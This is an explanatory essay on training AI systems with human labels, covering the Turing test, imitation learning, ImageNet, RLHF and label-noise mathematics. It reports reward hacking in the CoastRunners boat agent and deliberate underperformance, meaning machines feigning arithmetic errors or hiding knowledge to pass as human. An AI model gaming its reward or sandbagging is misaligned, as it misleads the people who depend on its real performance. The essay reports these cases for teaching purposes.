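# Imitating human labels as a goal for AI: acting humanly, acting rationally, and where imitation fails

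## What does it mean for a machine to act humanly, and what to act rationally?

Most machine learning systems learn from answers that people have given. To build a program that reads chest X-rays, engineers collect many thousands of films, ask radiologists to write a finding for each, and adjust the program until its findings match theirs. A label is the answer attached to a training example. It may be a category, as here, a demonstration of what to do, or a choice between two outputs. The person who supplies it is a labeller, who may be a paid crowd worker, an expert or an ordinary user. Supervised learning means fitting a system to examples so that its outputs match their labels. Engineers use it for programs that name the objects in photographs. The first stage of training a language model works in much the same way, except that the label for each stretch of text is the word its author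 wrote next.

A machine acts humanly if it behaves as people do, mistakes included. It acts rationally if it chooses the action with the best expected result for a given objective. People who train systems to imitate human labels seldom say which of these they are aiming for. Both aims lead to the same answers where people are reliably right, but they diverge where people err, because a system that matches its labels perfectly repeats the labellers' mistakes.

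### Four aims for artificial intelligence

The contrast in its usual form comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995 and in its fourth edition by 2020. They classify researchers' goals by subject, which is either thought or behaviour, and by standard, which is either fidelity to human performance or an ideal they call rationality, loosely "doing the right thing". These choices give four aims. Russell and Norvig add that people fall short of rationality because they make mistakes, some of them systematic, and not because they are unhinged.

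A hypothetical chest X-ray with a faint shadow shows how the four differ. Suppose five in every hundred such X-rays conceal a tumour, but radiologists, who see harmless shadows all day, almost always write "clear".

An X-ray reader that acts humanly writes "clear" when radiologists would miss the shadow. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in 1950 by the mathematician Alan Turing, introduced the classic test of this aim. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that later researchers settled on, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being. The X-ray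 reader would pass if a hospital doctor could not tell its reports from those written by radiologists, so missing the shadow as they do would count in its favour.

Cognitive modelling aims to make machines think humanly, so a program must reach its answer the way a person does. Giving the same answer as a radiologist is not enough. Researchers first need a theory of how people think, which they build from introspection, psychological experiments and brain imaging. They then write the theory as a program and compare the program with people. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon did this with their General Problem Solver of 1961. They cared less about whether the program solved its problems than about whether the order and timing of its steps resembled those of human subjects working on the same problems. An X-ray reader of this kind would have to examine the shadow for about as long as a radiologist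 does and dismiss it for the same reason. Researchers might check it against recordings of radiologists' eye movements. Russell and Norvig warn that in the field's early days, authors commonly argued that a program was a good model of how people do a task because it did the task well, or the reverse, although the two claims need separate evidence.

The third aim, thinking rationally, goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms, patterns of argument that yield true conclusions whenever the premises are true. Nineteenth-century logicians developed a precise notation for such arguments, and by 1965 programs existed that could in principle solve any solvable problem written in it. In practice, a few hundred facts could exhaust a computer's resources if the program had no guidance about which steps to try first. Much of what people know is also too uncertain to write down as logic, but probability theory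 can handle that uncertainty. An X-ray reader that thinks rationally would combine the shadow with the patient's age and history and correctly infer a five per cent chance of a tumour, but it would not go on to decide what to do about it.

Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. It picks the action *a* that maximises the sum of P(*s* | *e*) × U(*a*, *s*) over the possible states *s* of the patient, where P(*s* | *e*) is the probability of *s* given the evidence *e*, and U(*a*, *s*) is the value of taking action *a* when *s* is the true state. Suppose a follow-up scan carries a loss of 1 unit, counting money, radiation and worry, and always finds the tumour if there is one, while a missed tumour carries a loss of 100. If the probability of a tumour is 0.05, writing "clear" has an expected loss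 of 0.05 × 100 = 5, against 1 for the scan. The rational agent therefore orders the scan, even though its estimate, like the radiologists', is that the patient is probably healthy.

This definition doesn't require an agent to calculate at the moment it acts. Russell and Norvig give the example of jerking a hand back from a hot stove, a reflex that involves no inference and usually works better than careful thought would.

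### Why the textbook favours the rational agent

Russell and Norvig organise their book around the fourth aim, acting rationally, for two reasons. It is more general than the laws of thought, because correct inference is only one of several ways to arrive at a good action. It also suits scientific work better than either of the human-centred aims, because its standard has a mathematical definition, and an engineer can work back from that definition to a design that provably meets it. Nobody can do that with human behaviour, because it evolved to fit one particular environment and has no definition beyond the sum of what people do.

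They support the choice by comparing it to flight. Inventors made progress once they stopped copying birds and started using wind tunnels and studying aerodynamics, and no aeronautics textbook defines the goal as building a machine so much like a pigeon that it fools other pigeons. The comparison works well for X-rays, because whether a tumour is present doesn't depend on what a radiologist writes, just as whether an aeroplane stays up doesn't depend on whether it fools pigeons. It works less well where success depends partly on human judgement. Whether a sentence sounds natural to Finnish speakers is a fact about Finnish speakers, so a program that has to produce natural Finnish has no equivalent of aerodynamics to rely on. For tasks like that, the human standard is the right one or close to it.

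The preference for acting rationally comes with two qualifications. One is that perfect rationality, which means taking the optimal action every time, requires more computation than any machine can do in a complicated environment. Practical systems therefore aim for limited rationality, which means acting appropriately when there is too little time to work everything out. The earlier editions also include this qualification.

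The main change in the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is that it questions the rational-agent approach. Earlier editions sorted eight definitions of artificial intelligence from other authors into a table of four boxes, then argued for the rational agent. The fourth edition drops the table and calls the rational-agent approach the "standard model", in which people supply an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell and Norvig note that neighbouring fields do the same, since control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists describe people as maximising utility. But they say the standard model is probably the wrong one in the long run, because it assumes that people can state the objective completely and correctly. That is possible in chess, where the objective is part of the game, but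 not in driving. A car whose only objective was safety would never leave the garage, and nobody can say in advance exactly how much risk or annoyance to other drivers a quicker journey is worth. Russell and Norvig call the task of matching the machine's objective to what people really want the value alignment problem, and they look for a solution in machines that learn objectives from people.

The X-ray reader's decision also depends on the values it is given. The scan came out ahead only because of the figures 1 and 100, which are invented. If a missed tumour counted as a loss of 15 units, the expected loss from writing "clear" would be 0.75, less than the scan's 1, and the rational reader would write "clear" as the radiologists do. If its only objective were never to miss a tumour, it would send every patient for a scan. This weakens Russell and Norvig's second reason, because the rational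 standard is precise only after somebody has chosen the values, and for much useful work choosing them is the hard part. A radiologist's answer already contains some rough weighing of risks, even if nobody has written it down.

### A wrong sum

Turing saw that his game would reward mistakes. In a sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After a pause of about thirty seconds, the reply is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. It is unclear whether Turing planted the error, though the answer to a chess problem a few lines later, a mate in one move, is correct. The pause is deliberate, since a computer doesn't need thirty seconds to add two numbers.

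Turing considered the objection that an interrogator could identify a machine by its accuracy in arithmetic. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". To play the imitation game best, then, the machine has to calculate less accurately than it could. Turing also conceded that the game is unfair to machines. Slow and inaccurate arithmetic would immediately give away a man pretending to be a computer, and a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well anyway.

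On that answer, passing the game is evidence of intelligence, but a machine that fails may still be intelligent. The answer doesn't support making passing a goal for engineers, because someone who asks a machine to add 34957 and 70764 wants the correct sum, 105721, even if a person might get it wrong.

### Machines that pass

For most of the seventy-five years after Turing's paper, the test was a thought experiment with a poor record in practice. Turing's criterion was whether the interrogator goes wrong as often when a machine plays as when only people do. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People often quote this prediction as the pass mark, but, as *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out, it was separate from the criterion.

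Language models now pass the Turing test by the usual modern criterion. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report experiments whose first results they released in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then said which was the person. The programs replied after a short delay that depended on the length of the messages, an idea that goes back to Turing's thirty-second pause. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

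Jones and Bergen told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background, such as recent news. In some games the two main models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, also received a persona prompt telling them to write as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included an older model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the program for the person. Guessing would produce 50 per cent.

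| Program | Without persona prompt | With persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | – |

ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were trying hard enough to catch it most of the time. This matters because a rate near 50 per cent could also come from interrogators who were not trying. When the two newer models were given the persona prompt, the interrogators could not reliably catch either of them, and they picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in nearly three games out of four.

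The persona prompt changed how GPT-4.5 wrote but gave it no new knowledge of medicine or arithmetic, and its success rate doubled. Without the prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they cited a witness's lack of knowledge as the reason for a verdict, they were right more often than with most other reasons, because the witness who lacked knowledge tended to be the human. A model with broad general knowledge therefore has to appear not to know things to pass as human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence. They explain that a program could seem more human than people do because interrogators compare witnesses with their own picture of a human being, which real people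 do not always match.

One objection is that five minutes is too short. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that brief exchanges hide weaknesses in long-term coherence and abstract reasoning, so a pass shows only that engineers can optimise a system for a very simple version of the test. Jones and Bergen have since partly answered this objection by running a further 396 games of fifteen minutes each with 205 new participants. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Even with three times as long, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. But most interrogators were still chatting with strangers, and a longer chat is a weak test of abstract reasoning.

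Later studies have varied the language, the medium and the person to be imitated. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, a language with much less training text and a wide gap between its written and spoken forms. They had the model write its own role prompt so that their own prompting skill would not affect the result. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on language did worse than chance because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. The results show no sign that judges could spot the machine, but 36 games are too few to rule out a moderate ability to do so.

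The result is less complete when judges can hear a voice, which Turing ruled out by requiring typed answers. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that take in speech and reply in speech, and human judges classified about 73 per cent of dialogues correctly. Imitating one particular person may also be harder than imitating people in general. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and had that author's friends and colleagues chat with both. They picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. Twenty rounds are too few to show either that they did better than guessing or that the imitation works.

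### The aim of a system fitted to labels

A program trained on radiologists' findings to read X-rays has the aim of acting humanly in that narrow task, because the only standard applied in training is what the labellers wrote. The people who train it do not intend it to fool anyone, and it does not imitate the radiologists' prose or pauses or face an interrogator. Training raises the program's agreement with the labels (the next sections explain how), and a film the radiologists misread influences the program as much as one they read correctly.

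Such a program is already a rational agent, since it minimises a loss function, which Russell and Norvig list among the examples of their standard model. But its objective is to agree with people, while its users want to know about the tumour, so in the fourth edition's terms the objective differs from what the users want.

The usual way of grading these systems hides the difference between matching the labels and being right. Engineers hold back some of the labelled films, run the program on them and report how often its answers match the labels, which they call accuracy. Suppose each film is labelled either "tumour" or "clear", and the radiologists were wrong on 5 films in every 100. A program that matched every label, mistakes included, would score 100 per cent and rank above a program that was right about every patient, which would score 95.

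Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine that is working properly produces a false statement. A machine that has learned from radiologists to write "clear" on the film with the faint shadow, despite the tumour, makes only an error of conclusion. An engineer who checked it for faults would find that it does what its training rewarded.

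## Why were machines trained on human labels?

Engineers trained machines on human labels because people can often give the right answer without being able to explain how they reached it. Engineers had first tried to work out the correct method and program it directly, which could have avoided copying labellers' mistakes.

### Knowledge that experts could not write down

In the 1970s and 1980s many researchers built expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from a specialist. For example, an engineer would interview a doctor who treated blood infections and turn the answers into several hundred rules of the form "if these findings are present, suspect this organism". The doctor would then correct the results. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, a leader of this work, saw the interviews as its bottleneck, and builders came to call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A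 computer could apply rules much faster than engineers could extract them, and experts often couldn't say which rule they had used.

Sight and hearing were harder still, because people see and hear without any reasoning they can report. A program that names animals receives only the brightness of each pixel. To define a cat from pixel brightness, an engineer needs rules that cover a black cat, a cat seen from behind and a cat half hidden under a sofa. Speech is no easier, because the same word produces a different sound wave from each speaker and people leave no gaps between words.

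In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter attacking speech recognition. He complained, as Liberman recounts in *Fred Jelinek*, that its practitioners relied on inspiration or "untested rules" and built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, so that nobody learned anything. The letter helped stop most American research on the subject.

Frederick Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, replaced the rules with statistics. His approach searches for the word sequence *W* that makes P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*) largest, where *A* is the recorded sound. The first factor is the probability of that sound if someone spoke those words, and the second is the probability that anyone would say them. Engineers can estimate both by counting, the first from recordings with transcripts and the second from ordinary text. A transcript is a label, and the person who types it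 needs no theory of phonetics. Many researchers disliked this approach. Liberman remembers a student in the late 1970s quoting a professor of artificial intelligence: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." Jelinek's best-known joke was that his speech recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist, a remark that appears in the National Academy of Engineering's *Frederick Jelinek 1932-2010* (2011).

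Labels also addressed Pierce's complaint that nobody learned anything from failures. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, in which every group trained on the same material and took the same automatically scored test. Researchers grumbled that it felt like kindergarten. But the scores made it easy for newcomers to join and documented slow progress well enough to keep funding steady for decades. Engineers thus came to use labels to grade systems as well as train them, which may be one reason they so readily treated agreement with the labels as accuracy.

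### Learning to drive from a driver

A label can also record what a skilled person did. Around 1990 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network, ALVINN, to steer a converted Chevrolet van by copying a human driver. Pomerleau explains in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a programmer using the traditional approach would have had to decide which features of the scene mattered, write detectors for them, and devise a procedure for turning the features' positions into a steering direction. The programmer might have had to repeat all of this for a new kind of road, since a dirt track lacks the painted lines of a highway.

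ALVINN took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and had 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove the van at about 4 miles an hour, the training program paired each image with the driver's steering direction and adjusted the network to output that direction. After about five minutes, the network could drive along that road, including stretches it had not seen, at up to the van's top speed of 20 miles an hour. An earlier version had learned from 1,200 artificial road scenes, which took six hours of computing to generate, and Pomerleau judged that scenes of more complicated roads would be too hard to produce.

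The method had a problem that affects imitation in general. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the demonstrations never show how to get back there. If the van drifted to one side, the network would receive images unlike any in its training. So Pomerleau shifted and rotated each image by computer to make 14 more, in which the van appeared off-centre or pointing the wrong way. For each of these he used geometry to calculate the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for, which meant that only one label in fifteen came directly from the driver.

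The network learned to copy a driver's steering, but the steering didn't show which features of the scene to use. On a dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When it drove back the other way, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side.

### A million labelled photographs

Transcripts and driving lessons still took people's time, and researchers had to find and supervise those people. The internet removed much of this work for photographs, because researchers could get pictures from search engines and labels from strangers. The best-known result was ImageNet, which researchers led by Fei-Fei Li introduced in 2009. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

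The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The researchers searched for each category's name on several image search engines. Each search returned at most a thousand pictures, so they added related words ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced a large set of candidate pictures, many of them wrong.

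The researchers then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to check the candidate pictures. A worker saw a set of pictures with a definition of the category and marked those that contained the object. Workers made mistakes and disagreed, so several voted on each picture. The number of votes needed depended on the category. It might take five people to reach agreement on a Burmese cat, but far fewer on a cat. To decide how many votes to collect, the researchers had at least ten people vote on a sample from each category and estimated how reliable each pattern of votes was. They then collected votes on the remaining pictures until they reached a fixed level of confidence.

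Other people checked a sample of categories and judged 99.7 per cent of the pictures correctly labelled. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images from the later competition and found five errors. These checks established that the named object was in the picture, but not that the label was the best description of it. Later researchers found many more errors.

From 2010 the researchers ran an annual ImageNet competition on about a thousand of the categories, with 1,461,406 images in the first year. PASCAL VOC, the contest it followed, had 20 categories and 19,737 images that year, few enough for a small team to label. Entrants trained their programs on labelled pictures, and the programs then named the objects in test pictures whose labels the organisers withheld.

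In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition. Programs could make five guesses per picture, and all five of the network's guesses were wrong on about 16 per cent of pictures, against about 26 per cent for the runner-up. The competition had used human labels from the start, so labels alone don't explain the gap. The leading earlier systems relied on visual features that engineers had designed by hand, such as summaries of the edges in each patch of a picture, and used labels only to learn how to combine them. The Toronto network learned the features from labelled pictures as well, and needed more than a million pictures to do so. After 2012 most computer vision researchers followed its example, and the field came to depend on large sets of human labels.

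### Judging a backflip

Writing an objective as a formula turned out to be difficult too, even for games and robots. These seemed to need no labels, because an engineer could use the formula to train a system by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

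By the textbook definition, the agent was acting more rationally than the people, since it did better on the objective it was given. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, a bonus for progress towards a goal that makes learning easier. Such bonuses can change which behaviour scores highest, and here they made circling score higher than finishing. OpenAI suggested human demonstrations as one remedy, because nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish. Another was to have people judge the agent's attempts, and even a little of this feedback might have stopped the circling.

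The following year, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human judgement to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. Nobody could demonstrate the move, because no person has Hopper's body, and it is unclear how to write a formula that rewards a backflip, but anyone can recognise one. The agent began with more or less random movements. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, and the agent learned to move in ways that the model scored more highly. They then collected more comparisons on the agent's new behaviour. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and repeat.

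The reward model gives each clip a total score *R*, and the probability that the labeller prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the labeller's choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a labeller answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people occasionally pick the wrong clip even when the difference is obvious. This assumption lowers the 0.88 to about 0.84 and caps the prediction at 0.95, however large the lead.

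The researchers gave the backflip feedback themselves, so that result is little evidence of how ordinary labellers would do. In most of the other experiments, contractors gave the feedback after reading one or two sentences about the task. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true objective. Human feedback occasionally worked better than the true objective. In *Enduro*, a driving game, an agent seldom overtakes another car by chance and so rarely earns points, but the labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from.

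Labels collected only at the start of training did not work well. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, an agent trained with the resulting reward model sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played endless rallies. Preferences helped with the boat-race problem only while people kept watching the agent.

Human labels were cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing for one of their Atari experiments cost about $25.

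### Text as a store of demonstrations

People had been producing one kind of demonstration, writing, for centuries before researchers trained machines on it. Jelinek's group at IBM had already used the Canadian parliamentary record, which exists in English and French, to train translation programs on the work of official translators. Next-word prediction extends the idea to all writing. Each next word serves as a label, so a web page of a thousand words supplies about a thousand labels, and researchers need not hire anyone to write them.

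The people who wrote those pages, however, were not demonstrating how to help a user. A question on a web page may be followed by an answer, or by ten more questions if the page is an exam paper. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the objective of predicting the next word "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following instructions helpfully and safely.

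The researchers started with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained on internet text, and hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors wrote example replies to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce these replies. For a further 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's replies from best to worst. Ranking was an efficient way to collect preference labels, because a ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the language model to score highly on it, as Christiano and colleagues had done with Hopper. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT.

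Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to those of GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred the replies of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Training on demonstrations alone clearly improved the replies, and training on rankings improved them further. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from existing collections of language tasks. The resulting model did slightly worse than the one trained on the contractors' 13,000 prompts. One likely reason is that the collections favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, while more than half of customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

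These results measure what labellers liked. Ouyang and colleagues also hired people who had supplied no training data, to check that the model had not simply adapted to its own trainers, and found that the new group had similar preferences. But the researchers acknowledge that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general.

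### What each kind of label assumes

The cases above involve three kinds of label, which make different demands on the labeller.

| Kind of label | Example | What the labeller must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Category | A worker confirms that a photograph shows a whippet | Recognise the right answer among those the researchers have listed |
| Demonstration | A driver steers, or a contractor writes a reply | Do the task well, in the situations the system will meet |
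| Preference | A person picks the better of two clips | Tell which output is better from what is visible |

Preference labels require the least skill, which is why people could use them to teach a backflip. But labellers can only judge what they can see. Christiano and colleagues removed the usual penalty for needless force at the joints from their simulated robot tasks because labellers can't see force in a video. In *Qbert*, an arcade game, their agent never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

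Training on preference labels also treats quality as a single scale that fits everyone. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons. Some of the disagreement may have come from carelessness, and some from differences in taste or in how they read the prompt, since they had to guess what the customer who wrote it wanted. The reward model gives each reply a single score, which does not separate these causes. If half the labellers strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, it will score the two about equally, though none of the labellers would.

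### Who writes the labels now

The kinds of label used to train ALVINN, the 2012 ImageNet winner and InstructGPT are still in use. The main change is that language models now produce many of the labels. Anthropic described an influential version of this approach, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. A model criticised and rewrote its own replies according to a short list of written principles, and a model then used the same principles to choose the more harmless of two replies. These choices replaced human preference labels for harmlessness, while people continued to supply the labels for helpfulness.

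Demonstrations have changed in a similar way. According to its January 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model without demonstrations, on mathematics and programming problems with verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program computes without human judgment. That model solved problems well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, DeepSeek collected several thousand readable solutions, which models drafted and human annotators tidied. Later in training, it added about 600,000 reasoning examples that a model had written, after filtering out those with wrong answers or muddled text.

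People are still paid to label training data. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists data from labelling services and paid contractors among its training material, alongside data Anthropic generated itself. A model that writes labels learned much of its judgement from human text and feedback, so replacing a human labeller with a model doesn't necessarily remove the labeller's mistakes.

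## What does a system trained on human labels learn to do?

A system trained on human labels learns how often people give each answer to a given input. Whether it repeats their mistakes depends on how it uses those frequencies to choose an answer, and on whether the labellers make the same mistakes as each other.

### Why training reproduces the frequency of labels

A program that sorts X-rays gives each possible label a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. Suppose it gives the label "fracture" a probability of *q* for a wrist X-ray, and "clear" a probability of 1 − *q*. Engineers usually train such programs to minimise cross-entropy loss, which is −log *q* if the labeller wrote "fracture" and −log(1 − *q*) if the labeller wrote "clear". The loss is zero when the program gives the labeller's answer a probability of one, and grows without limit as that probability approaches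 zero.

Now suppose that many radiologists label this film, or films the program can't tell apart from it, and that 80 per cent of them write "fracture". The average loss is

−0.8 log *q* − 0.2 log(1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.5, the average loss is 0.69. With *q* = 0.99, it rises to 0.93 because the one label in five that is "clear" now adds a large loss. The minimum, 0.50, is at *q* = 0.8, the only point where the slope, −0.8/*q* + 0.2/(1 − *q*), is zero. Likewise, with any number of possible labels, the average loss is lowest when the program's probabilities equal *p*(label | *x*), the share of labellers who give each label to the input *x*.

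This calculation does not depend on whether the bone is broken. If the wrist is intact and 80 per cent of radiologists have misread it as fractured, the best value of *q* is still 0.8.

A real program only approximates this result, because it has limited data and can't represent every possible set of probabilities. Language models seem to come fairly close. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered questions directly, meaning that answers they assigned a probability of 70 per cent were right about 70 per cent of the time. Later training to follow instructions could destroy this calibration. Calibration is a weaker property than reproducing *p*(label | *x*) on every input, since a model can be too confident on some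 questions and too cautious on others and still be well calibrated overall.

### Two ways to turn probabilities into answers

A program that gives "fracture" a probability of 0.8 still has to choose what to write in the report. It can pick its answer at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that it writes "fracture" on eight such films in ten. This reproduces the labellers' inconsistency, and the same film may get different answers on different days. Language models usually produce text in roughly this way, one word at a time. Programs that sort pictures usually follow the most-common-label rule, answering with the label that has the highest probability.

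The effect of the most-common-label rule depends on the kind of errors labellers make. Random errors, such as a radiologist clicking the wrong box, vary from one labeller or occasion to the next, so the right answer is still the most common one and the rule removes the errors. When most labellers make the same mistake on a certain kind of case, the rule repeats it every time, even though some of them were right.

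### A worked example with X-rays

A hypothetical hospital illustrates both effects. Its labellers mark each X-ray "fracture" or "clear", and their errors on any given X-ray are independent. On 90 per cent of the X-rays, each labeller is right with probability 0.8. The other 10 per cent show subtle fractures, which each labeller identifies with probability only 0.3.

Suppose 90 per cent of X-ray films are ordinary, and a radiologist has an 80 per cent chance of labelling each one correctly. The other 10 per cent show subtle fractures, and a radiologist has a 30 per cent chance of catching each one. A radiologist is then right on 75 per cent of films overall. A program that has learned the frequencies of the radiologists' labels perfectly and draws its answers from them is also right 75 per cent of the time. If the program instead gives the most common label for each film, it is right on every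 ordinary film and wrong on every subtle fracture, so its accuracy rises to 90 per cent. A hospital that replaced its radiologists with this program would reduce its error rate from 25 to 10 per cent, but it would miss all the subtle fractures, including the 30 per cent that a radiologist would have caught.

Grading against the radiologists' own labels would again give the less accurate program the higher score. The most-common-label rule agrees with a labeller on 80 per cent of ordinary films and 70 per cent of subtle ones, so it scores 79 per cent. A program that was right about every bone would score 75 per cent, because it would agree with the labeller only when the labeller was right.

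Asking three people and taking the majority label raises label accuracy on ordinary films from 0.80 to 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, but lowers it on subtle fractures from 0.30 to 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216. The table gives the results for all three programs.

| Program | Right about the bone | Agrees with one labeller | Agrees with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws answers in proportion | 75% | 67% | 73% |
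| Most-common-label rule | 90% | 79% | 88% |
| Always right | 100% | 75% | 83% |

The share of correct labels has risen from 75 to 83 per cent, but the gap between the most-common-label rule and the program that is always right has also grown, from four percentage points to nearly six in the rule's favour. With hundreds of labellers per film, the rule would score almost 100 per cent and the always-right program about 90.

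### How much error the most common label can survive

The most-common-label rule gives the right answer for an input as long as that answer is the input's most common label. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls mistakes "class-preserving" when they meet this condition, and proves that no weaker condition guarantees that the best predictor of the labels is also the best predictor of the truth. The number of mistakes the condition allows depends on how they are distributed.

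Label noise does the least harm when it is uniform, meaning that mistakes are spread evenly across all the wrong labels. If there are *c* possible labels and a share ε of the labels given are wrong, the right label has a share of 1 − ε and each wrong one has ε/(*c* − 1). The right label is the most common as long as ε is below (*c* − 1)/*c*. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) call this threshold the tipping point in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. It is 50 per cent for two labels, 90 per cent for ten, and 99.9 per cent for a thousand, which is about the number in the ImageNet competition.

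Labellers tend to confuse particular categories, such as two similar breeds of cat. If the mistakes on a category are spread evenly over *s* wrong labels, each wrong label becomes as common as the right one when the error rate reaches *s*/(*s* + 1). If every mistake goes to the same wrong label, that rate is 50 per cent, however many categories there are.

These limits assume that each input has one definite answer. Often the image leaves the answer uncertain, and then far fewer mistakes can make the most common label wrong. Suppose that 60 per cent of films with a certain appearance come from broken wrists, and that labellers miss 30 per cent of fractures but never report one that isn't there. They will write "fracture" on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of these films, so the most common label is "clear" although a fracture is more likely. If they also wrongly reported a fracture on 30 per cent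 of the intact wrists, the share would rise to 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54 per cent and the most common label would be right again. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) gives the general condition for the most common label to be right when there are two labels. The condition limits the difference between the two error rates, most tightly where the truth is least certain.

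Mistakes that depend on the input can be harmless. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that with two labels the error rate can vary from one input to another without harm, provided that it is below one half on every input and doesn't depend on which label is true. An average error rate can't show whether this holds. In the invented hospital the labellers are wrong 25 per cent of the time overall, well below one half, but 70 per cent of the time on the subtle fractures. This pattern is likely in medicine, and *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) uses medical images as its standard example of errors that depend on the difficulty of the individual case.

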